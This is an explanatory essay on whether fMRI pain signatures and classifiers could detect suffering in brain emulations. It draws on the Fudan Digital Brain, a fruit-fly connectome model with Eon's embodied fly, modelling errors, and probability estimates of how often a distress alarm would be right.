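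The balloon model also assumes that the share of oxygen the tissue extracts depends only on blood flow. Under this assumption, when flow rises, oxygen use and the BOLD signal must both rise once the response has settled. Epp and colleagues found that BOLD and oxygen use moved in opposite directions in many voxels. They also looked at about 4,000 voxels where BOLD rose in one task and fell in another. In 48 percent of these, BOLD moved in the same direction as oxygen use in one task and in the opposite direction in the other. A separate constant for each region couldn't reproduce that, because the relationship between BOLD and oxygen use changes between tasks within the same voxel.

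Much of this disagreement may be noise, as *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* argues. But the assumption also fits poorly on average. With *E*<sub>0</sub> at 0.4, the balloon model allows oxygen use to rise by only about 1.4 percent for the average rise in flow that Epp and colleagues measured where BOLD rose. They found that oxygen use rose by more than twice that.

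### From blood to a score

A real scanner takes a reading every second or so and adds noise. *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio* kept one simulated value every 2.2 or 3 seconds to match the real scans it used for comparison. Stephan and colleagues add slow drift and random error to the predicted signal when they model real data.

Some scores depend on noise, which is a reason to add it to a simulated brain's otherwise perfect recording. Random noise makes a brain map larger overall without changing its average dot product with the signature. Cosine similarity divides by the size of the map, so noise lowers it. If noise made a real map 1.5 times as large, a similarity of 0.87 would fall to 0.58. A clean simulated map would then look more like pain than a real map with the same underlying response. Noise doesn't bias the dot product, though real scores would still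 vary more than simulated ones.

The signature applies to a map of how strongly each voxel responded to the stimulus, so researchers have to estimate those responses from the simulated time series, as they would for a volunteer. Then they have to align the map with the standard human brain. If they built the model from one person's MRI scan, they can simply reuse that person's alignment.

Applying the classifier is harder if the brain model is coarse. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) divides the brain into 378 areas. If each area gets one BOLD value, every voxel in it has the same value and any finer pattern is lost. Wager and colleagues found that the pattern within a single region could help distinguish pain from the response to seeing a photo of an ex-partner, so losing it could make the signature less specific to pain. The signature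 can't be aligned to a fly's brain, which has no cortex and no counterpart to most of the signature's voxels.

Researchers can then calculate the dot product, but they need a threshold to interpret this score, and thresholds already differ between real scanners. The best available remedy may be to scan the person the model is based on during painful heat and equally intense touch, then simulate both. If the person's scores clearly separated the two but the model's didn't, researchers would know something was wrong before drawing any conclusion about pain.

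### Simulated scans that already exist

Large brain models already produce simulated BOLD. The Virtual Brain, a widely used software platform, models the average activity of groups of neurons rather than each neuron. *TVB C++* (2024) describes a faster version that can convert this activity into BOLD using either the balloon model or a standard response curve applied to the activity over time. The platform can be used to build many different models, so no single figure describes how well it matches real scans.

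Lu, Du and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulate individual neurons. Their Digital Brain has up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and they built it from MRI scans of one of the paper's authors. They used the balloon model to calculate a BOLD signal from the simulated activity for each of nearly 24,000 voxels, then compared it with the man's real scans.

| Comparison | Correlation with real BOLD |
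|---|---|
| At rest, average over all voxels | 0.93 |
| Picture task, visual input region | Over 0.98 |
| Picture task, whole-brain average | 0.53 |
| Picture task, cerebellum | 0.79 |
| Picture task, subcortex | 0.37 |
| Picture task, brainstem | 0.35 |

The two highest figures come from fitting the model to the recorded data. At rest, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the strength of the synapses so that the simulated signal followed the recorded one. The researchers also shifted the simulated signal in time by the amount that gave the best average match. In the picture task, they fitted the input currents only in the primary visual cortex and let activity spread through the rest of the model, so the figures for other regions are a fairer test of the simulation. Those figures are lowest in the subcortex and brainstem, which is a problem for simulating pain because damage signals pass through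 both on their way to the cortex.

Even an excellent match would be little evidence about the neurons. To save computing time, Lu, Du and colleagues fitted a smaller network of 200 million neurons with an average of 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks built from the same estimates produced highly consistent BOLD signals. If a network with less than a four-hundredth of the neurons can produce nearly the same scan, we can't use the scan to determine which network is right.

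The Fudan group also applied a classifier trained on real brain activity to simulated activity, much as one would have to do with a pain signature. In each of 30 trials, the man looked at a picture and rated how pleasant it made him feel from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the classifier to predict these ratings from his real brain activity, using LASSO, the method behind the NPS. When they applied it to the simulated BOLD signal, its predictions correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation above 0.65 between the model and the real brain in the same kind of task.

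So a classifier trained on scans can get useful information from a simulated brain, at least one copied from the same person. But with only 30 trials, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.77. The classifier also seems to have been trained on the same 30 trials whose recorded visual activity was fed into the model. Some of what it detected may have been the man's own response to each picture, passed on through the simulation, and the result can be explained without supposing that the model found the pictures pleasant.

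Lu, Du and colleagues didn't apply a pain signature, but the same problem would arise if they did. Suppose they scanned a volunteer during painful heat, fitted the model's thalamus and insula to the recording, and calculated an NPS score. The score would probably be high, because the fitting would have copied the volunteer's activity into two regions that the NPS weights positively. It would therefore reflect the volunteer's response to the heat. To learn anything about the model, researchers would have to leave the fitted regions out of the score, or send the model realistic damage signals from its simulated body without fitting any regions during the painful trials.

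A simulated scan also loses most of the detail about individual neurons that makes a simulation valuable. In the mouse amygdala, neurons that respond to pain are mixed with neurons that respond to sugar, and a simulated voxel would combine their signals just as a real one does. The reason to accept this loss is that the signatures have been linked to human pain ratings only at the level of scans.

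### Neurons without labels

Researchers could avoid the blurring by training a classifier directly on the simulated neurons. They would know every spike exactly, with no blood flow to model and no scanner noise. Their recordings might still vary from run to run, because models like Fudan's add random background currents to the neurons. But a classifier learns from examples that someone has labeled as pain or not pain, and a complete record of the neurons doesn't include those labels.

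The labels for volunteers' brain scans are usually ratings. For a simulated brain, researchers could use the stimulus, the model's behavior, or its reports as labels. The table shows how each would label five invented situations in an emulation of a human brain with a simulated body.

| Situation | Stimulus | Behavior | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches a hot pan, pulls away and complains | Pain | Pain | Pain |
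| Cuts a finger without noticing | Pain | No pain | No pain |
| Jerks back from a pan that turns out to be cold | No pain | Pain | No pain |
| Lies still with a headache | No pain | No pain | Pain |
| Puts up with an injection and says it was fine | Pain | No pain | No pain |

Stimulus labels are the easiest to produce because the researcher chooses the stimulus, but a classifier trained on them learns to detect nociception. Complete access to the neurons makes this problem worse. The most reliable sign that something is burning the simulated hand is activity in the nerves coming from the hand, so a good learning algorithm would rely on those neurons and ignore the rest of the brain. The resulting classifier could reach 100 percent accuracy and still give the same answer if the emulation were under anesthesia.

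Behavior labels avoid this, but they would lead the classifier to rely more on neurons that control movement, much as Picard's facial signature seems partly to detect the act of making a face. The classifier would flag reflexes and could miss pain that doesn't show in the model's behavior. Researchers could instead use more demanding behavior, such as whether the model gives up a reward to avoid a stimulus. That would exclude simple reflexes, but the classifier would also learn to detect activity related to decisions, which depend on how strongly the reward motivates the model.

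The emulation's own reports are the closest equivalent to the ratings behind the NPS. They can label a headache that has no visible cause, and they can separate intensity from unpleasantness if researchers ask about both. But training on reports biases the classifier toward the neurons that judge the experience and choose the words. Reports can also be wrong, since someone may say an injection was fine out of politeness. The classifier is supposed to help us learn whether an emulation feels anything when it says "that hurts", but until we know that, we don't know whether a classifier trained on those words detects a feeling. Simulated flies and mice can't give reports at all.

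High accuracy wouldn't show which of these things a classifier had learned. Suppose the stimulus and the report agree on 950 of 1,000 trials. A classifier that detects nociception perfectly, and nothing else, would then predict the reports with 95 percent accuracy. Researchers would have to test the classifier on the other 50 trials, and preferably train it on many more where the stimulus and report disagree. For example, they could give the emulation identical burns and use only those where its reports differ.

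Researchers could run as many simulated trials as their computing time allowed. At Fudan's fastest reported speed, one second of brain activity takes 65 seconds to compute on about 14,000 graphics processors, so 1,000 trials of ten seconds would take about seven and a half days. But many of those trials would simulate burns, which might cause suffering if the model is capable of it.

An algorithm could also sort the model's activity into groups without any labels. It might well find a group of states that occurs during burns, cuts and headaches but not during loud noises. Researchers would still need outside evidence from the stimulus, behavior or reports to call that group pain. The result might not carry over to another emulation, since Lee's models of two women with fibromyalgia each failed when tested on the other woman.

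### Silencing and driving cells

A classifier shows only which brain activity correlates with a label, so researchers have to change the activity to find out what it does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, as a way to map causes in living brains. They also report that models of the fruit fly brain have predicted the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming. The Allen Institute says in an article on brain emulation that a digital brain could let scientists run countless virtual experiments.

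An experiment on pain could go like this:

1. Save the complete state of the model just before a painful stimulus.
2. Apply the stimulus and record whether the model escapes, what it reports, and whether it later avoids the place where it was hurt.
3. Reload the saved state, silence a chosen group of cells, and apply the same stimulus with the same random background currents.
4. Reload it again and silence an equal number of cells chosen at random, to check that any effect is specific to the chosen group.
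5. Reload it once more and activate the chosen cells without any stimulus.

A researcher could reload a simulated brain to the same state before each trial, which is impossible with a living brain. The reloaded model would have no memory of the first stimulus and no expectations from earlier trials, so its response wouldn't shrink with repetition as it did in Iannetti's volunteers. It would also have no time to reorganize, as Roger's brain could. And a researcher could silence one cell without silencing its neighbor, which a stimulating electrode in a patient can't do.

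A single pair of runs would still not be enough. In a network this complicated, silencing a few cells can shift the timing of spikes everywhere, and some of the resulting changes in behavior may be accidental. Researchers would therefore repeat the comparison from many saved states and with different random currents. They should also check that an effect persists with a smaller time step, because the simulation introduces numerical errors. When the Fudan researchers compared time steps of 1 millisecond and 0.001 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5 percent over one second, and such errors tended to grow in longer simulations.

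Researchers also couldn't test every combination of cells. Even a fly's brain has nearly 10 billion possible pairs of neurons. If two cells can each do the other's job, silencing either one alone would change nothing, and researchers could wrongly conclude that neither matters. They would need some idea of which cells to test, perhaps from experiments like the one where Corder and colleagues silenced the neurons that seem to make pain unpleasant for mice.

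The experiment works only if the model can do what the researchers want to measure. A model without a body can't escape, and one whose synapses never change can't learn to avoid anything. The Digital Brain has no self-organized learning, so researchers can't currently use it for the avoidance test.

With a suitable model, researchers could use the same method to check a brain signature. They would silence the cells that complaints and avoidance depend on, simulate the scan again and see whether the NPS score fell. If avoidance stopped but the score stayed high, the signature would be tracking nociception in that brain. No scanner study could test this as directly, because researchers can't silence a chosen set of cells throughout a volunteer's brain.

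Suppose the researchers eventually find a group of cells with these effects. When the cells are silenced, the emulation can still say where the heat is and how strong it is, but it no longer complains, pulls away or learns to avoid the heat. When the researchers activate the cells without any heat, it begs them to stop. This would be good evidence that the cells make pain aversive, and so that the emulation's pain processing has an affective part as well as a sensory one.

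But someone who thinks that emulations feel nothing would have predicted the same results. An emulation copies the causal organization of a brain, so copies of the neurons that make a person complain and pull away should make the emulation do the same, whether or not it feels anything. Since the results are about as likely on either view, the Bayes factor between the two is close to 1. When a human patient begs a surgeon to stop stimulating part of the brain, we take it as a sign of suffering because we already believe that people can suffer, but the same words from an emulation give us little reason to believe that emulations can.

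## What happens to the reading when the simulation departs from biology?

A simulated scan, or an experiment that silences simulated cells, is evidence about a brain only if the model's neurons behave roughly as real ones would. Current models leave out a lot of biology, including some that probably affects how bad pain feels.

### What current models leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues graded existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all of them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine are still largely missing. Many models have no simulated body to send signals to the brain. Others lack plasticity, hormones, or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

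Researchers don't yet know which of these a faithful model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list minimum requirements for an emulation on their website, but include neither neuromodulation nor plasticity, so a model could count as an emulation without them. Neuromodulators would also be difficult to add, because researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds in the brain.

Neuromodulators are probably the most serious omission for the unpleasantness of pain. Remifentanil, which made breathlessness less unpleasant but hardly less intense, acts on the same receptors as the brain's own opioids. A model without opioid signaling might therefore get the intensity of pain right and the unpleasantness wrong. The error could go in either direction, since the model would also lack one of the brain's ways of dampening pain.

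Missing body signals matter more for some kinds of suffering than for others. S.M., who had almost no fear of snakes or knives, panicked when she inhaled carbon dioxide. A simulated brain without lungs or blood would receive the signals that set off her panic only if someone programmed them.

A model without plasticity might still respond normally to a brief burn, but its synapses couldn't undergo the changes after a nerve injury that seem to make even a light touch painful. Hormones can change the response to the same stimulus over minutes or hours. The role of glia in how bad pain feels is harder to judge.

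### A fly brain built from its wiring

The best current example of what these omissions do is a model of the fruit fly brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Each of the 127,400 model neurons adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. When neuron *i* fires, the voltage of neuron *j* changes by

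$$\Delta V_j = \pm\, W\, n_{ij}$$

Here *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from neuron *i* to neuron *j*. The sign is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, depending on which neurotransmitter an algorithm predicted for neuron *i*. *W* is the effect of a single synapse. It is the same everywhere in the brain and is the only number the researchers adjusted. They took the rest from earlier research and, as Mineault points out, gave every neuron the same threshold and delay.

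This simple model predicts the behavior of a fly's feeding circuit surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types one at a time in the model, which predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, or mouthpart. When they used light to activate the same cell types in living flies, 10 of those 11 caused extension, and so did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 cell types, though it missed four of the 14 that had an effect.

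Another of the model's successes depended on its wiring. With the real connectome, activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations.

In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, but the model doesn't predict this. Phantom seems to inhibit a second neuron, Scapula, which would otherwise inhibit a third, Roundup, that drives the feeding movement. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so Scapula has no activity for Phantom to suppress. A model of a human brain with the same flaw would miss any pain, or any relief from pain, that depends on releasing neurons from inhibition.

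The other error involves a cell type called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides, small proteins that often act as neuromodulators. They suppressed a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea cells, and feeding changed as if they had silenced the cells. The connectome correctly shows where Usnea connects, but a model built from it alone omits a signal that Usnea probably depends on.

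Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. This matters little for predicting which cells trigger feeding, but it would be a serious problem for a pain marker with a fixed threshold.

### Why lifelike behavior is weak evidence

Shiu's brain model is the one that Eon Systems connected to a simulated body in March 2026. The company's chief executive then said on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In Eon's video, the fly walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

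1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, activates the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward". A real fly has over 1,000 such neurons.
4. The body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses.

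The body model includes controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The brain model can trigger walking, but these controllers move the legs. Eon Systems acknowledges that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a body can hide the brain model's errors. If the brain sends a badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga went further, saying that any random network might produce a walking fly when connected to this body in the same way. Philip Shiu, who built the brain model and now works at Eon, agreed that the result is not a full copy of a fly and prefers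 to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting the 302-neuron connectome of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, rewarding it for matching recordings of real flies. Although worms have no legs, the combined model walked very realistically.

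All the learning took place in the network between the brain and the legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. eLife's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes an even simpler case, in which an artificial network trained on real flies' movements made a virtual fly walk and fly.

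Suppose the sphinx limped away after someone burned its simulated foot. A trained network could easily produce the limp, so we would learn almost nothing about the worm neurons from it. Reading those neurons wouldn't help either, because the connections are random, and a neuron that detects chemicals in a living worm might receive the angle of a fly's knee.

Researchers therefore have to check the internal activity separately. For example, a real fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies asks whether a digital fly has the same compass activity, and whether its neurons match a real fly's even when it isn't performing a task. Researchers could also shuffle the connections, as Shiu did for feeding. If a model behaved just as well with shuffled connections, its behavior wouldn't be evidence that the wiring was right.

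The complete map released in September 2026 includes the fly's nerve cord, which passes signals between the brain and the body. A model built from it could eventually replace some of the ready-made controllers. But a connectome doesn't give the exact strength of each synapse or the electrical properties of each neuron, so the model would still need checks on its internal activity.

### Why the human signature doesn't fit a fly

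Even a perfect fly emulation couldn't have a Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) score, because a fly has no cortex to align the signature with. A fly's brain is also too small. Its volume is about 0.04 cubic millimeters, so nearly 800 fly brains would fit into one of the voxels that Mouraux and colleagues used, and a whole brain would give a single value with no pattern to score. And because flies carry oxygen to their tissues mainly through air-filled tubes instead of in blood, a real fly has no BOLD signal to imitate.

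Researchers could build a separate marker for flies by recording neurons while living flies encounter harmful heat. Without pain ratings, though, it would probably be a marker of nociception or avoidance.

Eon told The Decoder in March that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse does have a cortex, including an insula and a cingulate, but its whole brain would fill only about 14 of those voxels. As with macaques, researchers would have to decide which parts of the mouse brain correspond to which parts of a human brain.

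### How errors in a model change the score

Researchers could compute an NPS score for a human emulation, but errors like those in the fly model could make it misleading. The table applies the invented three-voxel signature from earlier (weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2; threshold 1.0) to a correct model and several faulty ones.

| Map | Voxel A | Voxel B | Voxel C | Score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
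| Painful heat, correct model | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Warmth, correct model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Painful heat, all activity halved | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Warmth, all activity doubled | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 | 0.71 |
| Painful heat, wrong inhibition | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Runaway activity | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.80 | 0.56 |
| State unlike any in a real brain | 0.0 | 0.5 | −6.0 | 1.35 | 0.36 |

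A model in which every synapse is too weak or too strong could have half or double the normal activity. A fixed threshold then gives wrong answers, as it does when people's blood vessels differ, but a forced choice between two conditions still works.

But a forced choice needs a state of the same system that researchers know is painless. They can ask a volunteer whether they are in pain. Turning off the heat doesn't guarantee that an emulation is free of pain, because it might be based on someone with chronic back pain, or a fault in the model might cause constant pain. If both states were painful, the test would still classify one as more painful, and researchers might assume the other was painless.

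A forced choice also assumes that the error is the same in both states. Neuromodulators change how strongly neurons respond from one moment to the next, so a model that simulates them badly could have a different error in each state. In this example, the order reverses if the model's responses to painful heat are all less than 40 percent of their correct strength while its responses to warmth are correct.

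An error in a single connection can be worse than an error everywhere. Suppose one inhibitory connection is too strong, so that voxel A responds to painful heat with 0.4 instead of 2.4. The painful map then scores 0.55, below the warm map's 0.62, and the forced choice picks the wrong map. Cosine similarity also ranks the two maps in the wrong order. This could easily happen in a model like Shiu's, where a wrong prediction about a neurotransmitter turns excitation into inhibition.

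### Checking what went wrong

We can't tell from a wrong score whether the model has also lost the function the marker is supposed to detect. An emulation with the faulty connection in voxel A might still process pain just as the original person did, if the activity that makes pain unpleasant lies elsewhere. Roger's case suggests that this can happen in a living brain, since he still suffered from cold water after losing most of the tissue the NPS relies on. In such a case, both the NPS and a simple count of active pain matrix regions could miss the pain.

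To find such an error, researchers could give the emulation and the person it came from the same range of stimuli, then compare their ratings of unpleasantness and how much reward each would give up to avoid each stimulus. If these matched but the NPS scores didn't, the error would more likely be in the scores. The comparison would have to include unfamiliar situations, because a model can learn to imitate a person's ratings.

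A simulation can also reproduce a neural signal without the function that normally accompanies it. In an emulation without opioids or other neuromodulators, the thalamus and insula might respond normally to a burn even though nothing made the burn unpleasant. The NPS and a classifier trained on the stimulus would probably both still give high scores.

The fly demonstrations include a simple version of this problem. Eon Systems says the activity in its fly's visual system is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Carboncopies reports that this was the activity lighting up in the video, so anyone who watched it for signs of distress would have been looking at neurons with almost no influence on the fly's behavior.

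Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) describes another project, in which a programmer gave a fly model 100 dollars to trade bitcoin. A profit activated 15 reward neurons, and a loss activated two neurons that respond to unpleasant stimuli in real flies. A marker based on those two neurons would detect every loss, but only because the programmer had connected them to the price of bitcoin.

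Researchers can test whether a signal has a function by silencing the cells that produce it and seeing whether complaints and avoidance continue. They could also simulate anesthesia and check that the marker stops responding. Propofol strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signal, so they could approximate it by strengthening the model's inhibitory synapses. But a model with only generic excitation and inhibition might respond differently from a real brain, so researchers need to check this test against recordings from anesthetized people.

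A simulation can also fail in a different way, through runaway activity. If inhibition is too weak, active neurons excite others until much of the brain is firing, as in a seizure. The whole pain matrix would then be active, much as it is after a sudden loud noise. In the table, runaway activity scores 1.80, higher than real pain, and is also classified as pain in a forced choice against warmth. Cosine similarity does better here because equal activity everywhere doesn't match the pattern of weights.

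To detect runaway activity, researchers can count the active neurons and look for activity that continues long after the stimulus ends, or that is the same whether the stimulus is a burn, a touch or a tone. When Shiu and colleagues strongly activated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded, so activity did not run away in that test. But runaway activity isn't necessarily painless. People usually lose consciousness when a seizure spreads through the whole brain, yet electrical stimulation of the insula alone can hurt. A small burst of activity in the insula might therefore be painful in an emulation that can feel pain.

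A faulty model can also enter a state that no living brain has ever been in, as in the last row of the table. Voxel A doesn't respond, and activity in voxel C falls far below its resting level. Because voxel C has a negative weight, the fall raises the score to 1.35, and the test flags the state as pain. A signature scores any map, however strange, and a classifier trained on normal simulated neurons would also lack examples of such states.

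The low cosine similarity of 0.36 is a warning that the map looks little like the pain pattern. A better check would compare the state with a large collection of recordings from living brains and withhold the score if nothing similar appeared, but no such collection is complete. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded about half of a worm's neurons at once and about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain, usually for minutes or hours. In people, they can record individual neurons only in tiny areas. A state might therefore seem new only because nobody has recorded it. Even if it is new, the comparison can't show whether it is painful.

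## How far should a distress signal in a simulated brain change our beliefs?

Suppose a pain marker flags activity in an emulation of a human brain. Before concluding that the emulation is suffering, researchers have to determine whether it can feel anything at all and, if so, whether it is suffering now. Researchers already assume that human volunteers can feel, so in people a marker only has to help determine whether they are suffering now.

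An accurate emulation of a brain would produce the same distress signals whether or not it felt anything, just as it would give the same results in experiments that silence simulated cells. Someone who doubts that even a perfect copy can feel therefore has no reason to change their mind when such a signal appears. The signals can still help researchers judge how accurate a copy is. If a simulated burn set off nothing like the human response, they would suspect the model.

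Measurement can help us judge digital suffering only once we have some reason to think there is a feeling to measure. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint prompted by Eon's virtual fly, is therefore at most half right when it claims that brain emulation turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of measurement.

### Reasoning from a human to a copy

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a way to prevent suffering in digital minds without first finding the correct theory of consciousness. They call it Access, Monitor, Prevent:

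1. *Access.* Create an advanced digital system only if a gradual series of possible systems connects it to a normally functioning human. Each step may replace at most a tenth of the system, and must preserve its organization in enough detail to determine how it would behave. Nobody has to build the series, but the laws of nature must allow it.
2. *Monitor.* Work out which states the system is likely to enter when it runs, and so which experiences it is likely to have.
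3. *Prevent.* Keep it out of any state that has the functional markers of suffering in humans, for example by shielding it from harmful stimuli.

The first step relies on philosopher David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) In this thought experiment, surgeons gradually replace a woman's neurons with chips that do the same job while she holds a painfully hot cup. If the cup felt pleasantly warm by the end, then replacing some tenth of her brain must have changed what she felt by a noticeable amount. The surgeons could keep both the neurons and the chips for that tenth and use a switch to flip her experience back and forth. But since both circuits do the same job, she would notice nothing and keep saying that the cup hurt. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could miss such changes, so they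 conclude that the copy's experiences are probably similar to hers.

Saad and Bradley conclude only that the copy's experiences are similar to ours *if it is conscious*, which leaves open whether it is. Chalmers has a companion argument that tries to settle this by imagining that experience fades as chips replace neurons, while the person insists that it is as vivid as ever. Saad and Bradley don't need that argument for their purpose, because a copy that feels nothing can't suffer, and one that feels as we do shouldn't suffer if researchers keep it out of the states in which we suffer.

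The argument fails if the copy is inexact. Suppose the chips leave out the effects of the brain's own opioids. Flipping the switch might then make the cup hurt more, and the woman could say so. A change in experience that she notices and reports is plausible, so we could no longer infer the copy's experience from hers. Researchers could try to save the inference by requiring only a rough match, such as pulling away from burns and complaining about them, but a laptop also matches a human if the standard is rough enough. Saad and Bradley recognize this problem and leave open how far the standard can be relaxed.

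No current model comes close to meeting this standard. The Fudan group's Digital Brain can't learn the way the man it was modeled on does, and a fly model isn't a copy of any human. Researchers would also have to establish the match before building the system, because under the first step they can't build it to find out. Even a perfect match would support only the claim that the copy's experiences aren't *very* different from the human's, so the copy might feel mild pain when the human feels none.

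The third step also has a weakness, because it requires markers that are present whenever a human suffers. Saad and Bradley's markers include reports, behavior and whatever neuroscience discovers. The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) alone would not be enough, because it mostly misses the distress of rejection.

### Does it matter what the copy runs on?

On some theories, even an exact digital copy of a brain may feel nothing. One is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds, roughly, that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical state as a whole constrains its own past and future more than its separate parts do. Consciousness then depends on how the hardware is physically connected, whatever program it runs. An ordinary computer that simulates a billion neurons uses circuits that aren't connected like neurons, so according to the theory it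 would have little or no consciousness, even if every simulated spike came at the right moment. A machine with a physical component for each neuron, wired as in a brain, might have much more.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to being alive. Brains regulate temperature, blood chemistry and much else to keep the body alive, and Seth thinks feelings are rooted in this regulation. A computer model of a stomach doesn't digest anything, and a model of a brain might similarly process a burn without any pain. Eric Mandelbaum suggests in *Everything and More* (2022, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability*, 2022) that consciousness might arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than whole neurons to be conscious.

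The dancing qualia argument gives some reason to doubt all these views. After replacing the woman's neurons with chips, the surgeons could let an ordinary computer calculate the output of a tenth of the chips, then another tenth, until only software was left. If integrated information theory is right, her consciousness would shrink during this process without any change in what she said. Saad and Bradley count this as a further reason to reject the theory, though they note that its defenders could accept the argument by combining the theory with certain accounts of how experiences cause things.

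A biological naturalist can reply that the series of replacements is impossible. Besides firing, neurons take in nutrients, repair themselves and respond to hormones. If these processes affect when a neuron fires, a chip might have to carry out all of them to do the same job, and would then be more like a living cell than a computer. This is a serious reply because it disputes a factual premise, and nobody has replaced enough neurons to test that premise.

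In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg suggests that we may have to build a human emulation and ask whether it is conscious and in pain. But an accurate copy of a person would say yes whether or not it felt anything, and if it said no, the copy would most likely be faulty.

Any probability that an emulation can feel has to come mostly from judgments about theories of consciousness and the quality of the copy. Someone might put 40 percent on the view that an accurate digital copy can feel, and 50 percent on this copy being accurate enough. That gives a 20 percent chance that it can feel.

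### How often would an alarm be right?

These invented numbers illustrate the second question. A marker gives a reading every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 94 percent, about what the NPS achieved in telling pain from warmth in its first two studies. Assume for now that the emulation can feel and is in pain during 1 percent of the readings.

The marker then flags about 81 of the 86 painful readings, but also about 513 of the 8,554 painless ones, so only 14 percent of the alarms are right. If there is a 20 percent chance that the emulation can feel, the chance that a given alarm indicates pain is 20 percent of 14 percent, or about 3 percent. We can multiply the two because an emulation that can't feel would set off just as many alarms.

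The table adds two variations. In one, the marker is only as accurate as the NPS was at distinguishing pain from warmth in its third study. In the other, the emulation is a copy of someone who is often in pain.

| Case | True alarms a day, if it can feel | False alarms a day, if it can feel | Chance an alarm is right, if it can feel | Chance an alarm is right, if there is a 20% chance it can feel |
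|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% sensitivity and specificity, pain in 1% of readings | 81 | 513 | 14% | 3% |
| 85% sensitivity, 78% specificity, pain in 1% | 73 | 1,882 | 4% | Under 1% |
| 94% sensitivity and specificity, pain in 30% | 2,436 | 363 | 87% | 17% |

Waiting for several alarms in a row might not help much, because the marker's errors probably wouldn't be independent. Finger tapping raises the NPS score for as long as a person taps, so an emulation using its simulated hands could set off a long run of false alarms. If the errors were independent and each pain lasted at least half a minute, three consecutive alarms in the first case would be right 97 percent of the time in an emulation that can feel.

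No number of alarms could raise the chance of suffering above 20 percent, our original estimate of the chance that the emulation could feel. Even an alarm from a perfect marker would show only that the emulation was in the state that hurts in a human. To raise the chance further, we would need better evidence about consciousness or about the accuracy of the copy.

These figures also depend on the assumption that the same pattern of activity means the same thing in the emulation as in a person. The blogger jacktlab questions this in *Can brains suffer?* with the example of a brain in a vat, stimulated as if its hand were burning. If the brain were connected to a human body, its signals would make the body scream and pull away, but the same signals could make a suitably built robot laugh and move closer. If the brain has no body, it is unclear what makes its state pain rather than joy. jacktlab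 acknowledges that phantom limb pain suggests a brain can hurt without an injured hand. For an emulation copied from a person, that person's own body is a reasonable guide to what its signals mean. There is no such guide for a system like the digital sphinx, whose worm neurons received their inputs from a fly's body through random connections.

### What silence is worth

Suppose researchers think that, if the emulation can feel, there is a 50 percent chance that burning its simulated hand will hurt. They burn the hand, and the marker is negative. How much this should reassure them depends on the marker's sensitivity in this emulation, which they don't know. In the table, specificity is fixed at 94 percent.

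| Sensitivity in the emulation | Chance of pain after silence |
|---|---|
| 94% | 6% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 6% | 50% |

In the last row, the marker is positive no more often when the emulation is in pain than when it isn't, so a negative result is no evidence that the emulation is free of pain. This could happen if the activity that makes pain unpleasant had moved to a region the marker doesn't measure, as it may have in Roger's brain.

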